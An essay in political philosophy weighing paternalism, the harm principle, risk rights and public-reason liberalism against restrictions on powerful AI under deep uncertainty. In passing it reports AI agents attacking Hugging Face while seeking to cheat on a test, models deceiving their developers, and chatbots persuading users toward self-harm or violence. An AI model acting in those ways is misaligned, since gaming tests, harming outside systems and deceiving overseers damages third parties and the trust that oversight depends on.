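# Whether Experts May Restrict Powerful Technology Under Deep Uncertainty About Catastrophe

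## The question and the terms it turns on

In June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, switched off its public model Fable 5 for all customers because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it, as the company explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Disputes over such restrictions are old. Governments, professional bodies and companies have long restricted access to dangerous things on the advice of experts, and few people object when a regulator holds back a drug until trials show what it does. People disagree more when the feared harm is a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a society or the whole world, and nobody can establish how likely it is. Some people want a small group of experts, officials or companies to hold back powerful AI under those conditions, while others call this paternalism, or coercion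 without adequate reasons.

The question has several parts, and people who agree on most of them can still disagree about the answer. The first is who restricts whom. A ministry may restrict a company, a company may restrict its customers, or scientists may restrict one another. An expert-led constraint is a restriction whose content or timing is decided mainly by people chosen for their knowledge, rather than by voters or those it binds. The second part is whether the restriction serves the good of the person restricted or of everyone else. The third is the evidence for it, which may be accident statistics, experiments, forecasts or argument alone. The fourth is what gives someone the right to impose it. Possible sources of that right are the law, ownership, superior knowledge and emergency.

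### Paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin supplied much of the vocabulary for arguing about whose good a restriction serves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, he defines an act or omission as paternalistic towards a person if it interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy, happens without their consent, and is done only because whoever does it believes it will make that person better off or otherwise promote their good. "Without consent" is wider than "against their will" because it also covers people who don't know about the interference and so have neither agreed nor refused. Disputes over technology mostly concern the narrower case, in which people object and the authorities go ahead for the objectors' own good.

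The word "only" in the last condition is hard to apply. Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, mentions a law that made motorcyclists wear helmets. Its sponsors may well have wanted to protect riders from themselves, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld it partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin thought this reasoning very dubious, but he conceded that almost any paternalistic law can also be justified by its effects on other people. Whether a restriction is paternalistic therefore depends on the reasons behind it, not on its text. A government acts paternalistically if it withdraws an AI model to stop users from harming themselves, but not if it withdraws the model to stop them from attacking a power grid. A restriction meant to prevent a global catastrophe serves both purposes, because the people who lose access are among those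 who would die. Under a strict reading of "only", such a restriction is not paternalistic, though it may be objectionable on other grounds.

Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. In the standard example, from Mill, a man is about to step on to a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks his language to warn him. A soft paternalist holds him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage and, if he does, lets him cross. Hard paternalism also permits overriding informed, voluntary choices. A helmet law is hard paternalism for a rider who knows the accident figures and still prefers to ride without a helmet. As Dworkin notes, supporters of helmet laws often reply that the rider underestimates the danger, which brings their defence closer to soft paternalism.

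The bridge example assumes that someone on the bank knows the state of the bridge. If the engineers disagree about whether it will hold, it is unclear what an informed choice to cross would be, or who could say that the walker has failed to make one. Experts disagree in this way about AI, which makes the soft paternalist's usual defence harder to use for AI than for helmets.

Paternalism can also be pure or impure, depending on whose liberty it restricts. In pure paternalism, the people restricted are the same people protected, as when a town forbids swimming at a beach with no lifeguard. Impure paternalism also restricts others, as when a state bans the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers. Dworkin distinguishes this ban from stopping a factory from polluting the air, because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, while people downwind of a factory have no such choice. The harm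 from cigarettes requires "the active cooperation of the victim". He adds that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than the pure kind, because the manufacturers lose some of their liberty for someone else's benefit. On this test, a rule against selling a chatbot on which its customers may become dependent is impure paternalism, but a rule against selling a model that would help a customer make a pathogen is closer to the pollution case.

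Dworkin also describes a kind of compulsion that people often mistake for paternalism. Suppose all the workers in a trade want a forty-hour week, but each would gain by working longer while the rest kept to the limit. A law enforcing the limit gives them what they already want but cannot secure by choosing separately. AI developers might be in the same position if each would prefer to go more slowly provided its rivals did too. A binding rule would then be no more paternalistic than the forty-hour law. Whether developers have that preference is a question of fact, and the argument fails for any developer that does not.

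### The harm principle

The classic rule against paternalism comes from *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He meant the rule to cover coercion by public opinion as well as by law.

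Mill called his harm principle "one very simple principle," but Dworkin finds at least two principles in it. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, which Dworkin supposes only extreme pacifists or anarchists would dispute. The second is that a person's own good is never a good enough reason, and nearly all of the philosophical dispute has been about this claim. The word "sometimes" is Dworkin's, but it fits Mill's view that society should leave even harmful conduct alone when trying to control it would do more damage than the conduct itself. A restriction on AI that passes Mill's test of preventing harm to others is therefore permissible in principle, but its defenders still have to show that it would do more good than harm.

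Mill's rule protects conduct that affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", so the informed customers of a risky product are not victims in his sense. People can also be answerable for failing to prevent harm, although Mill wanted much more caution in compelling them on that ground. He excluded children from the rule, along with whole societies that he considered backward, for which he accepted despotism as long as it aimed at improvement and achieved it. Anyone who uses Mill to argue against rule by the knowledgeable has to address that passage, since it allows some people to decide that others are not yet fit to judge for themselves. As stated, the rule also sets no threshold for how likely a harm must be, a point Mill returned to later in the essay.

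### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes. For example, no one can predict the next throw of a fair die, but the chance of a six is one in six. A trader who loses $600 every time a six comes up will therefore lose about $100 a throw over a long run. Knight observed that over a large number of ventures, losses of this sort become a fixed cost.

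If an urn holds a hundred red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, we know the possible outcomes of a draw but not the odds. Knight used "uncertainty" for such unmeasurable chances, and economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. His examples came from business judgement, where each situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. The urn is a milder case, because a few dozen draws would give a fair idea of what it holds. We can't sample in this way when a decision can go wrong only once, and for everybody.

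With a new technology, informed people may not even agree that an urn is the right picture. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as the condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how a system works, the probabilities of its main variables, or the value of the outcomes. One person may see advanced AI as more powerful software, whose faults engineers will find and repair as they always have. Another may see it as closer to an agent, which could act to prevent its own repair. Each can derive a probability of disaster from their own model, but averaging the two figures would not show which model is right. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about values, such as how much present people should give up for the safety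 of people not yet born.

Knight did not think that the difference between risk and uncertainty always mattered in practice. He wrote that someone facing a single isolated decision expresses an opinion as a fraction and then treats it like any other probability. He doubted that a sensible person would regard many decisions as truly isolated, but he made an exception for a decision that puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. Catastrophe fits that exception rather well. An insurer can pool thousands of house fires, but there is no pool for the end of civilisation, even if its probability were known exactly. Knight's remark is also a reason to read expert estimates with caution, because an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent may be expressing an opinion as a fraction, which looks the same as the known probability of a die roll.

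The distinction affects what one should ask of experts. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that society needs scientific evidence for its decisions, but that predictions, the usual way of bringing expert knowledge to policy, can often undermine trust and lead to worse choices when uncertainty is deep. His doubts are unsurprising, since he works on alternatives to prediction. Even if he is right, experts may be worth listening to about what could happen when their probabilities are of little use. People arguing about AI tend to overlook this possibility.

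### Degrees of coercion

Advice leaves a person with every option they had before. Mill thought we may reason with people, persuade them or plead with them even where we may not compel them. Nudges, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call them, are close to advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as changes in how choices appear that forbid nothing and leave incentives much as they were. A warning label is an example.

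A company that refuses to sell a model removes an option without ordering anyone to do anything, and outsiders remain free to build or buy another. It is doubtful that the company has interfered with their liberty at all. In an example from Dworkin, a father who doubts that one child can manage money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to name a liberty that the father has infringed. Would-be customers of an AI company are in much the same position. The comparison weakens as the number of sellers falls. If only three companies can make a product and all three withhold it, customers face something very like a ban, though no legislature has voted for one.

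Regulation attaches legal conditions to an activity, such as a test before release, a licence, or a limit on who may buy. Penalties enforce these conditions. In Dworkin's example of professional licensing, people who practise without a licence face a fine or jail. He also lists milder rules that withhold legal help instead of punishing people, as when courts decline to enforce certain contracts. Prohibition bans an activity entirely and enforces the ban with penalties. The duration of a measure also matters, since a two-week ban may restrict people's freedom less than a licensing scheme with no end date.

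Real measures do not always fit at one point on this scale. A request from a government has the form of advice, but the company that receives it knows that an order may follow. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI, another American developer, complied with a government request to release new models only to a few trusted partners at first, but said that this should not become the normal arrangement. OpenAI's compliance seems to fall somewhere between a free choice and obedience to a command.

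### Being right and being entitled

Legitimacy is the moral right to make a decision and enforce it, which is different from the decision being correct. A diner who sees rats in a restaurant kitchen may be right that the restaurant should close, but being right does not entitle the diner to padlock the door. A health inspector is entitled to close it, and keeps that authority even after closing a clean kitchen through an honest mistake.

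Mill wrote of governments that silence opinions, "The best government has no more title to it than the worst." His claim does not apply directly to dangerous technology, where his own principle gives society a say, but it shows that a power can be illegitimate however well its holder would use it. Dworkin looks for legitimacy in people's consent to a system of government, rather than to each protective measure. They might reasonably agree to let elected representatives safeguard their interests in certain limited ways, as a kind of insurance against their own ignorance and weakness of will. He grants that this comes close to signing a blank cheque and so needs carefully defined limits. Unelected experts would have to get their authority from such representatives or find another source for it.

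Anthropic made both kinds of complaint about the June order. It said the government was wrong on the facts, because the weakness found in the model's safeguards was narrow and did not justify a recall. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and that the order did not meet this standard. The company had an obvious commercial interest in making both complaints, but either could be sound without the other.

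The second kind of complaint becomes more important under deep uncertainty. If informed people cannot agree beforehand whether a restriction is correct, hindsight may not help much. When no catastrophe follows, the restriction may have prevented one or may have been pointless from the start. People living under a restriction can often judge who made the decision, and how, long before they can judge whether it was right.

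### Four positions

The argument from protection is that people who develop or release a dangerous technology expose others to a chance of harm, which philosophers call risk imposition, and that stopping them is no more paternalistic than stopping a drunk driver. Its liberal critics reply that coercion requires public justification, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and that a disputed forecast of catastrophe is not such a reason. Defenders of extraordinary control argue that, to avoid human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, a society may be justified in accepting powers that it would refuse for any lesser purpose. Advocates of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, hold that people who understand a danger better should therefore have more say over what to do about it.

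## Restriction as protection of other people

When the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company, and his previous employer OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026). The accusation concerns consent as well as recklessness, because most of those lives belong to people who never agreed to the risk. If he is right, a rule that stops the companies is no more paternalistic than a rule against firing a rifle across a public road, even though that rule also protects the shooter.

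Defenders of restriction start with the people whom a misused AI model endangers, who, like people downwind of a factory, cannot opt out. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are...* reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in its IPO prospectus. An investor who reads that warning can decline to buy the shares but, like everyone else, remains exposed to the risk.

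Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026) that AI is just a product, and that society could pause its deployment until reasonably certain it won't cause harm. The columnist who quoted him imagined an aircraft maker selling tickets for an untested jet and a drug company selling an untested pill. The jet is the better comparison, because a crash could also hurt people who never chose to fly. An untested pill mainly endangers the patient who takes it, and withholding it from a patient who knows that and still wants it is paternalism, even though the practice is familiar.

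### Mill's bridge and "definite risk"

Mill's bridge example is stricter than the versions philosophers usually retell. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill let an official or a passer-by seize a man trying to cross a bridge only if someone had "ascertained" that it was unsafe and there was no time to warn him. Mill thought this does not infringe the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. When there is "only a danger of mischief", Mill argued, nobody else can judge whether the man's reason for crossing is worth the danger, so bystanders should warn him and let him go unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

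Mill's reason for letting the man cross the bridge applies only if he would fall alone. Suppose he is driving a bus with forty passengers. He may know how much he wants to reach the other side, but he cannot judge that for the passengers, and warning him does not protect them. An AI developer is more like the bus driver than the man on foot, so Mill's reason does not carry over to AI, even though nobody has established that AI will cause a catastrophe.

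Mill applied a looser standard to dangers that fall on others. He wrote in the same chapter that "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference, but does not always do so. In chapter IV, he wrote that "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public takes a case out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law.

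A risk seems to be "definite" in Mill's sense if we can say who might be hurt and how, or which duty someone has neglected, even if we cannot say how likely the harm is. He would not punish a man simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, and he did not ask how likely a crime was during that policeman's shift. He contrasted definite risks with "merely contingent" or "constructive" injury, where a person's conduct breaks no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible hurt to any assignable individual except himself. If "definite" meant "having a known probability", the danger from advanced AI would not qualify.

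On this reading, the law can still restrict AI when the probability of harm is uncertain. Doubt about whether the technology could lead to the harm at all is more of a problem, and it varies with the kind of danger. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, pointed out that testers can check whether a model breaks into existing systems (Ostrovsky, 2026, *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, TIME, reprinted by Jaano Junction). Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TIME that people are known to commit cyberattacks, but that there is no comparable sample of biological attacks.

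Loss of control over AI is the most disputed danger, since some informed people doubt that it could happen at all. It has been harder to call this danger "merely contingent" since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones described hundreds of agents coordinating the attack while they looked for ways to cheat on a test. The incident showed that a developer's experiment can harm an outside company. It did not show that AI could cause human extinction, which would need separate evidence.

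Critics of restriction can find support in Mill as well. He regarded trade as a social act, so on his view an AI company cannot claim that its sales are nobody else's business, but he worried about the liberty of buyers. He wrote that the state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because poison also has innocent uses, he preferred a warning label and a register of each buyer's name, address and stated purpose. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because that would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. In April 2026, OpenAI decided to offer GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to "qualified customers", which is closer to the certificate than to the register. Mill also warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it,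 because they can fairly say that almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

But a register of poisons deters murder only because a poisoner expects the police to trace the purchase. It would do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and tracing the culprit does little good after a pandemic. Mill was thinking of harms that a society survives and then investigates. So someone who accepts his harm principle can reasonably want stronger measures against a catastrophe than he proposed, though his warning about prevention is a reason to keep them few.

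### Rights against risk

Mill was mainly concerned with when society may interfere. Later philosophers asked what people are owed when someone else puts them in danger. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, began with strong individual rights and asked what to do about acts that might violate them. One possibility is to allow any risky act as long as whoever commits it compensates the victims. Nozick objected that people would then live in fear, including many who never came to harm and so would never be compensated. Compensation would also be impossible after a catastrophe. A company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a pandemic, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay, so people can be protected from such events only beforehand.

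Nozick's main example was private justice. He argued that people who enforce their own rights put their neighbours at serious risk of open conflict, or at least in fear of it, so a dominant protection agency may forbid them to do so but must then compensate them (Fraser Institute, *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). This is a notable concession from a libertarian, since it allows prohibition because of what someone might do. He made a similar point about an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. That person might never have had a seizure at the wheel, so those the ban makes safer should compensate for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. He did not think anyone owed compensation to a man forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process, because neither has lost an activity that plays an ordinary part in people's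 lives.

An AI company ordered to stop training a dangerous model looks more like the manufacturer, while a clinic that loses a tool it depends on looks more like the driver. On Nozick's view, the people made safer would owe the clinic compensation.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the principle that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless something outweighs it. Without exceptions, this right would forbid driving, because every driver exposes pedestrians to some chance of death. Ignoring risks below a certain probability would avoid this problem, but no one has proposed a credible way to derive the limit, according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, and it is implausible to set one without regard to benefits. Nozick could not see a principled place to draw the line either.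 A limit would also be of little use under deep uncertainty, because nobody could say whether the risk from AI fell below it.

Hansson accepts exposing a person to a risk if, and only if, the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This exception to the right not to be exposed to risk does not depend on a probability limit. Roads more or less qualify, because pedestrians also take buses and may one day need an ambulance, and the same traffic laws bind every driver. AI qualifies less easily, because a few companies create a danger for about eight billion people, some of whom have benefited little from it. Cheaper medicine and faster science may eventually reach nearly everyone, but Hansson requires grounds for overriding the right, so doubt about whether AI works to people's advantage counts against those who impose the risk.

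The usual objection is that delay also harms people. If a model would have sped up the discovery of a cure, patients die because someone withheld it. A defender of restriction can answer that the regulator did not cause the disease, and that putting people in danger is worse than failing to rescue them. That answer works well enough against a demand that the government fund the research, but it is weaker when the government forcibly stops a willing scientist from helping a willing patient.

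Some philosophers would say that a developer who risks a catastrophe wrongs nobody if no catastrophe follows. David McCarthy and John Oberdiek, whose articles Steigleder cites in *Risk and Rights*, instead defend rights against the imposition of risk itself, so that a developer could wrong people without ever harming them.

None of these rights depends much on how many people are at risk. You have the same complaint about a one in ten million chance of death whether you are the only person exposed or one of eight billion. Yet the expected number of deaths is close to zero in the first case and 800 in the second, and in a global catastrophe the deaths would happen all together or not at all. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe deserves special treatment because of its size needs a further argument.

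### Who bears the danger

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests sorting the people affected by a risk into three roles, which can overlap: those exposed to it, those who benefit from it, and those who decide about it. A restriction on AI is most clearly paternalistic when one person fills all three roles.

| Who bears the danger | Example of a restriction | Is it paternalistic? |
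|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Barring adults from a companion chatbot on which they may become dependent | Yes: soft if they do not understand the danger, hard if they do |
| Identifiable other people | Withholding a model that helps users break into hospital computers | No |
| Everyone, including the developer | Halting work on a model that might escape human control | Not if it protects people who object; partly, if it also protects people who accept the danger |
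| Future people | Blocking a system that could permanently take control away from later generations | No |

Russell told the Los Angeles Times that AI models have persuaded some people to kill themselves and others to commit mass murder. If so, restricting a single chatbot could protect users from themselves and also protect strangers from users.

When everyone is in danger, a restriction also protects the developer, much as stopping a drunk driver may save the driver. To test whether the restriction needs a paternalistic justification, one can leave out the benefit to the people it restricts and see whether the remaining reasons are sufficient.

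Future people cannot accept or refuse a gamble that affects them. Extinction complicates an appeal to their rights, because it would leave no future people to have been wronged. The appeal is easier to defend for disasters with survivors, whose descendants would inherit a ruined or oppressive world.

### When most people accept the gamble

Suppose that 80 per cent of adults want powerful AI and accept the danger for the sake of cures and wealth, while 20 per cent refuse. Restricting the technology overrides the majority, partly for their own good, but permitting it exposes the minority to a risk they have rejected, because the danger cannot be confined to those who accept it.

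The majority's position has a legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that no wrong is done to someone who consents. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's warning that the harm principle without this maxim "collapses into paternalism". A government that invokes harm to others therefore cannot count willing people among the others. Pope's definition of paternalism is also stricter on governments than Dworkin's. Pope calls a restriction on self-regarding conduct paternalistic if it is "primarily" for the good of the person restricted, whereas Dworkin requires that to be the only reason. A regulator who mainly wanted to protect the 80 per cent from their own choices, and mentioned the rest as a pretext, would have a paternalistic motive in Pope's sense, even though developing AI is not self-regarding.

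Defenders of restriction reply that the majority can consent only for themselves. Mill allowed people to regulate their joint affairs by mutual agreement if these affect "no persons but themselves", and he did not hold anyone to agreements that violate the rights of third parties. Thirty passengers who want to cross a doubtful bridge cannot commit the other ten by a vote. Mill also thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A society that risks permanently losing control to machines may be doing something similar. The analogy is imperfect, however, because the slave's loss is certain while the society's is only a risk, and Mill's rules allow a mountaineer to risk death, which would also end all his future choices.

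Opponents reply that this gives every dissenter a veto. Someone always objects to a dam, an airport or a nuclear power station, and a society that needed unanimous consent would build none of them. Opponents can add that a ban lets the minority impose something on the majority, who must bear the diseases and poverty that AI might have relieved. Defenders of restriction also cannot easily dismiss the majority as uninformed, because voters who know that the experts disagree and still want to go ahead have understood the main thing there is to know. Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk.

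Both replies have force. The minority has a real, non-paternalistic complaint, but this does not give it a veto over every public risk. The complaint is strongest where the damage would be irreversible, because people who lose a vote on an airport can campaign to close it later, but an extinction could not be undone. Under Hansson's exception, the majority can also make sure that the minority shares the benefits and has a say in the safeguards, rather than only outvoting it. Liberals disagree about whether the majority must also offer reasons that the minority could accept.

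### Who sets the limit

Even if restriction protects other people, someone has to decide how much danger is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In Hansson's terms, a company that sets its own threshold is both beneficiary and decision-maker, while most of the people exposed are neither. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds too.

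Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, wanted companies, governments, academics and civil society to set the thresholds through joint deliberation. They recommended including safety margins in case estimates are wrong, and comparing a model with a base case to show how much danger it adds. They preferred setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now to setting exact ones later, and favored erring on the side of safety where data are scarce.

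They also acknowledged that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Regulators have therefore turned to substitutes for these estimates. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation as one way to identify high-risk models. Others look at what a model can do, which Raman and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for risk. A capability test at least suits Mill's idea of a definite risk, since testers can establish that a model gives working instructions for a weapon without knowing how many people would use them. The test cannot settle how much danger people should have to accept from strangers, so it matters who takes part in that decision.

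The same paper's list of intolerable risks is much wider than the argument from protection can support. It includes economic loss and an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Mill denied that people who lose out in fair competition have any right to protection from that loss, so in his view a translator who loses work to a cheaper machine has suffered hardship but has not been wronged. Values often change through persuasion, which Mill defended. There could be other good reasons for regulating technology that causes either, but they would differ from the reason for stopping a drunk driver, which is to protect other people.

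Companies have proposed their own legal thresholds. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic put forward a safety bill that would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. By adopting this threshold, a legislature would give it an authority it lacks as one company's policy.

Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told TIME in April 2026 that society does not let companies decide how much toxic pollutant to put in his child's drinking water, because that is the government's decision. People can argue about whether the government does the job well, he said in the article, which Jaano Junction reprinted, but "it's about the separation of powers". The comparison is apt in that a bystander cannot choose which AI models exist, just as a child cannot choose another water supply. It is less helpful for setting the limit, because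 an inspector can measure the lead in water and consult studies of its effects on children, but nobody has an instrument that measures the chance of losing control of an AI system.

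## The liberal objection to coercion on contested beliefs

Liberal critics of restriction think a government should not compel people on the basis of an estimate that those people have no good reason to accept. If a government forbids a company to release an AI model, the company can fairly ask why. Officials might answer that several experts put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent. The company could reply that other experts put it close to zero, and that nobody can show who is right. The critics would side with the company even if AI later turned out to be dangerous.

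The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A government must justify its use of power to the people it governs.
2. It should not limit their freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
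3. Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are beliefs of this kind.
4. Such estimates therefore cannot justify restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's odds must be able to explain them to the public, because people cannot opt out of a policy as they can decline a bet on the Kentucky Derby. The policymaker can do this only if the forecaster has explained the odds first. They think explanation matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. For example, a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, would require the people who stand to gain from them to give them up because of a speculative danger.

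They argue that forecasts of extinction are guesses because forecasters have no similar past events, tested theory or relevant track record to work from. They present this as a limit of today's evidence, which could in theory change.

The argument is narrower than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts in private decisions, so by their standard a developer does nothing wrong if it holds back its own model because of a colleague's hunch. The argument also removes only one reason for restriction. Their conclusion that governments should reject restrictions on AI development requires the further premise that no other reason is good enough. A rule against selling a tool for breaking into hospital computers, for example, could be defended with test results and past break-ins, without mentioning extinction.

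### Rawls, Quong and Gaus

Narayanan and Kapoor call the rule against coercing people on the basis of contested beliefs a core principle of liberal democracy, and cite no philosopher for it. Many liberals would reject it. Mill asked whether conduct threatens other people, and did not require everyone to agree on the answer. The rule comes from public-reason liberalism, a later school whose members think coercion needs public justification.

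John Rawls gave the school its best-known statement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He observed that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. He argued that since political power belongs to all of them, they should exercise it under a constitution whose essentials they can all reasonably be expected to endorse. He defined reasonable citizens as people who are willing to offer and keep fair terms of cooperation and who accept that others may disagree in good faith, so a person can be reasonable in his sense and badly mistaken about AI.

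Rawls's requirement is narrower than the rule Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. He applied it to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and listed pollution-control statutes among the ordinary laws that usually fall outside it. Requiring a licence to sell a dangerous model looks rather like pollution control, but a ban on publishing research or code affects freedom of speech, which Rawls counted among the basic liberties.

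Jonathan Quong would apply the requirement to laws of every kind where possible, but he distinguishes two sorts of disagreement in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). In a foundational disagreement, people share no premises to argue from, as when a believer and an atheist dispute whether God forbids work on Sundays. In a justificatory disagreement, they recognise the same basic reasons but weigh them differently. Quong thinks a state may act on one side's conclusion in a justificatory disagreement, since the other side can see that it rests on reasons they also accept.

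Gerald Gaus set a stricter test in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He presumed in favour of liberty, so anyone who wants to interfere must justify the interference to each person concerned, and each may judge it by their own values. A rule fails if some of them, after adequate reflection, have reason to prefer no rule at all. A moratorium on AI would probably fail, because a developer who reasonably thinks the danger negligible would rather have no rule. A duty to report accidents might pass. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to Gaus, though few governments could meet his test, because on almost any issue somebody would rather have no rule.

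### Is a forecast like a religious doctrine?

Rawls allowed citizens to appeal to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Taken literally, this rule excludes forecasts of extinction from AI, which are highly controversial, but it also excludes the claim that advanced AI is safe. The rule is too strict. In the first weeks of an epidemic, experts may disagree tenfold about how many of the infected will die, and a government limited to uncontroversial science could not close schools until they agreed.

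People who oppose a ban on a dangerous model share the interest it is meant to protect, which is staying alive, and dispute only how likely the model is to kill anyone. Their disagreement with the ban's supporters therefore looks justificatory in Quong's sense, although he mainly had disputes about justice in mind. This differs from a ban on Sunday trading that rests on obedience to God, which an atheist does not regard as a good.

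Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that the disagreement goes deeper. A 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk paid participants for persuading one another, but few of them changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that extend well beyond AI. For example, two people may disagree about AI because only one of them trusts a long chain of reasoning that no experiment has tested. More data about AI would not necessarily settle their disagreement, and in that respect they do resemble the believer and the atheist.

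*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a later essay by the same authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives a reason to doubt the comparison. It describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. It likens this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. Yet it also says that evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences in worldview between the two camps. It is hard to hold both views without qualification. If misalignment is like the asteroid, the dispute is an unresolved scientific question, and a provisional estimate of the risk is no more a doctrine than the astronomers'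 figure was.

Their claim about forecasts seems right for the bare numbers but doubtful for the reasons behind them. An official who says only "10 per cent" is asking sceptics to defer, but one who can describe a test in which a model deceived its developers, and explain why a more capable model might do so with worse results, gives them something to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an engineering problem. Reasonable people can debate on shared terms whether engineers can solve it.

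### Resilience against nonproliferation

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that will transform society over decades and that people can keep under control. They admit that policymakers cannot be sure of this. A government would concentrate power over AI in a few hands to guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence, but would spread that power widely to guard against terrorists, hackers and exploitative companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise is unlikely to work, so they ask policymakers to prefer measures that people with very different values can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove false.

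One such measure is to reduce the uncertainty. Governments can fund research into how criminals actually use AI, a subject on which Narayanan and Kapoor find strikingly little knowledge. They can also tell researchers what kinds of evidence would influence policy, and require companies to report failures. Narayanan and Kapoor would judge every AI policy partly by its effect on the evidence. This does not always favour openness, because although outsiders can study an open-weight model more easily, a company can more easily monitor how people use a model that stays on its own servers.

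Most of the programme concerns resilience, the capacity of a society to cope with harm and keep functioning. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a thief sends a deceptive email to obtain passwords. A thief and a marketer can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so training it to refuse would obstruct both. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the recipient whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which also hinders attackers who never use AI.

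They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations have powerful AI, whether by export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce it, because the technical knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also say it creates single points of failure. If thousands of services depend on one permitted model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. A country that has relied on restricting access to a capability has few other defences when a thief copies the model.

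That is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but a weaker one against using it as one defence among several, since restrictions don't stop anyone from building other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions draw attention away from sturdier defences. This may well describe how politicians behave, but it doesn't show that they have to choose between the two.

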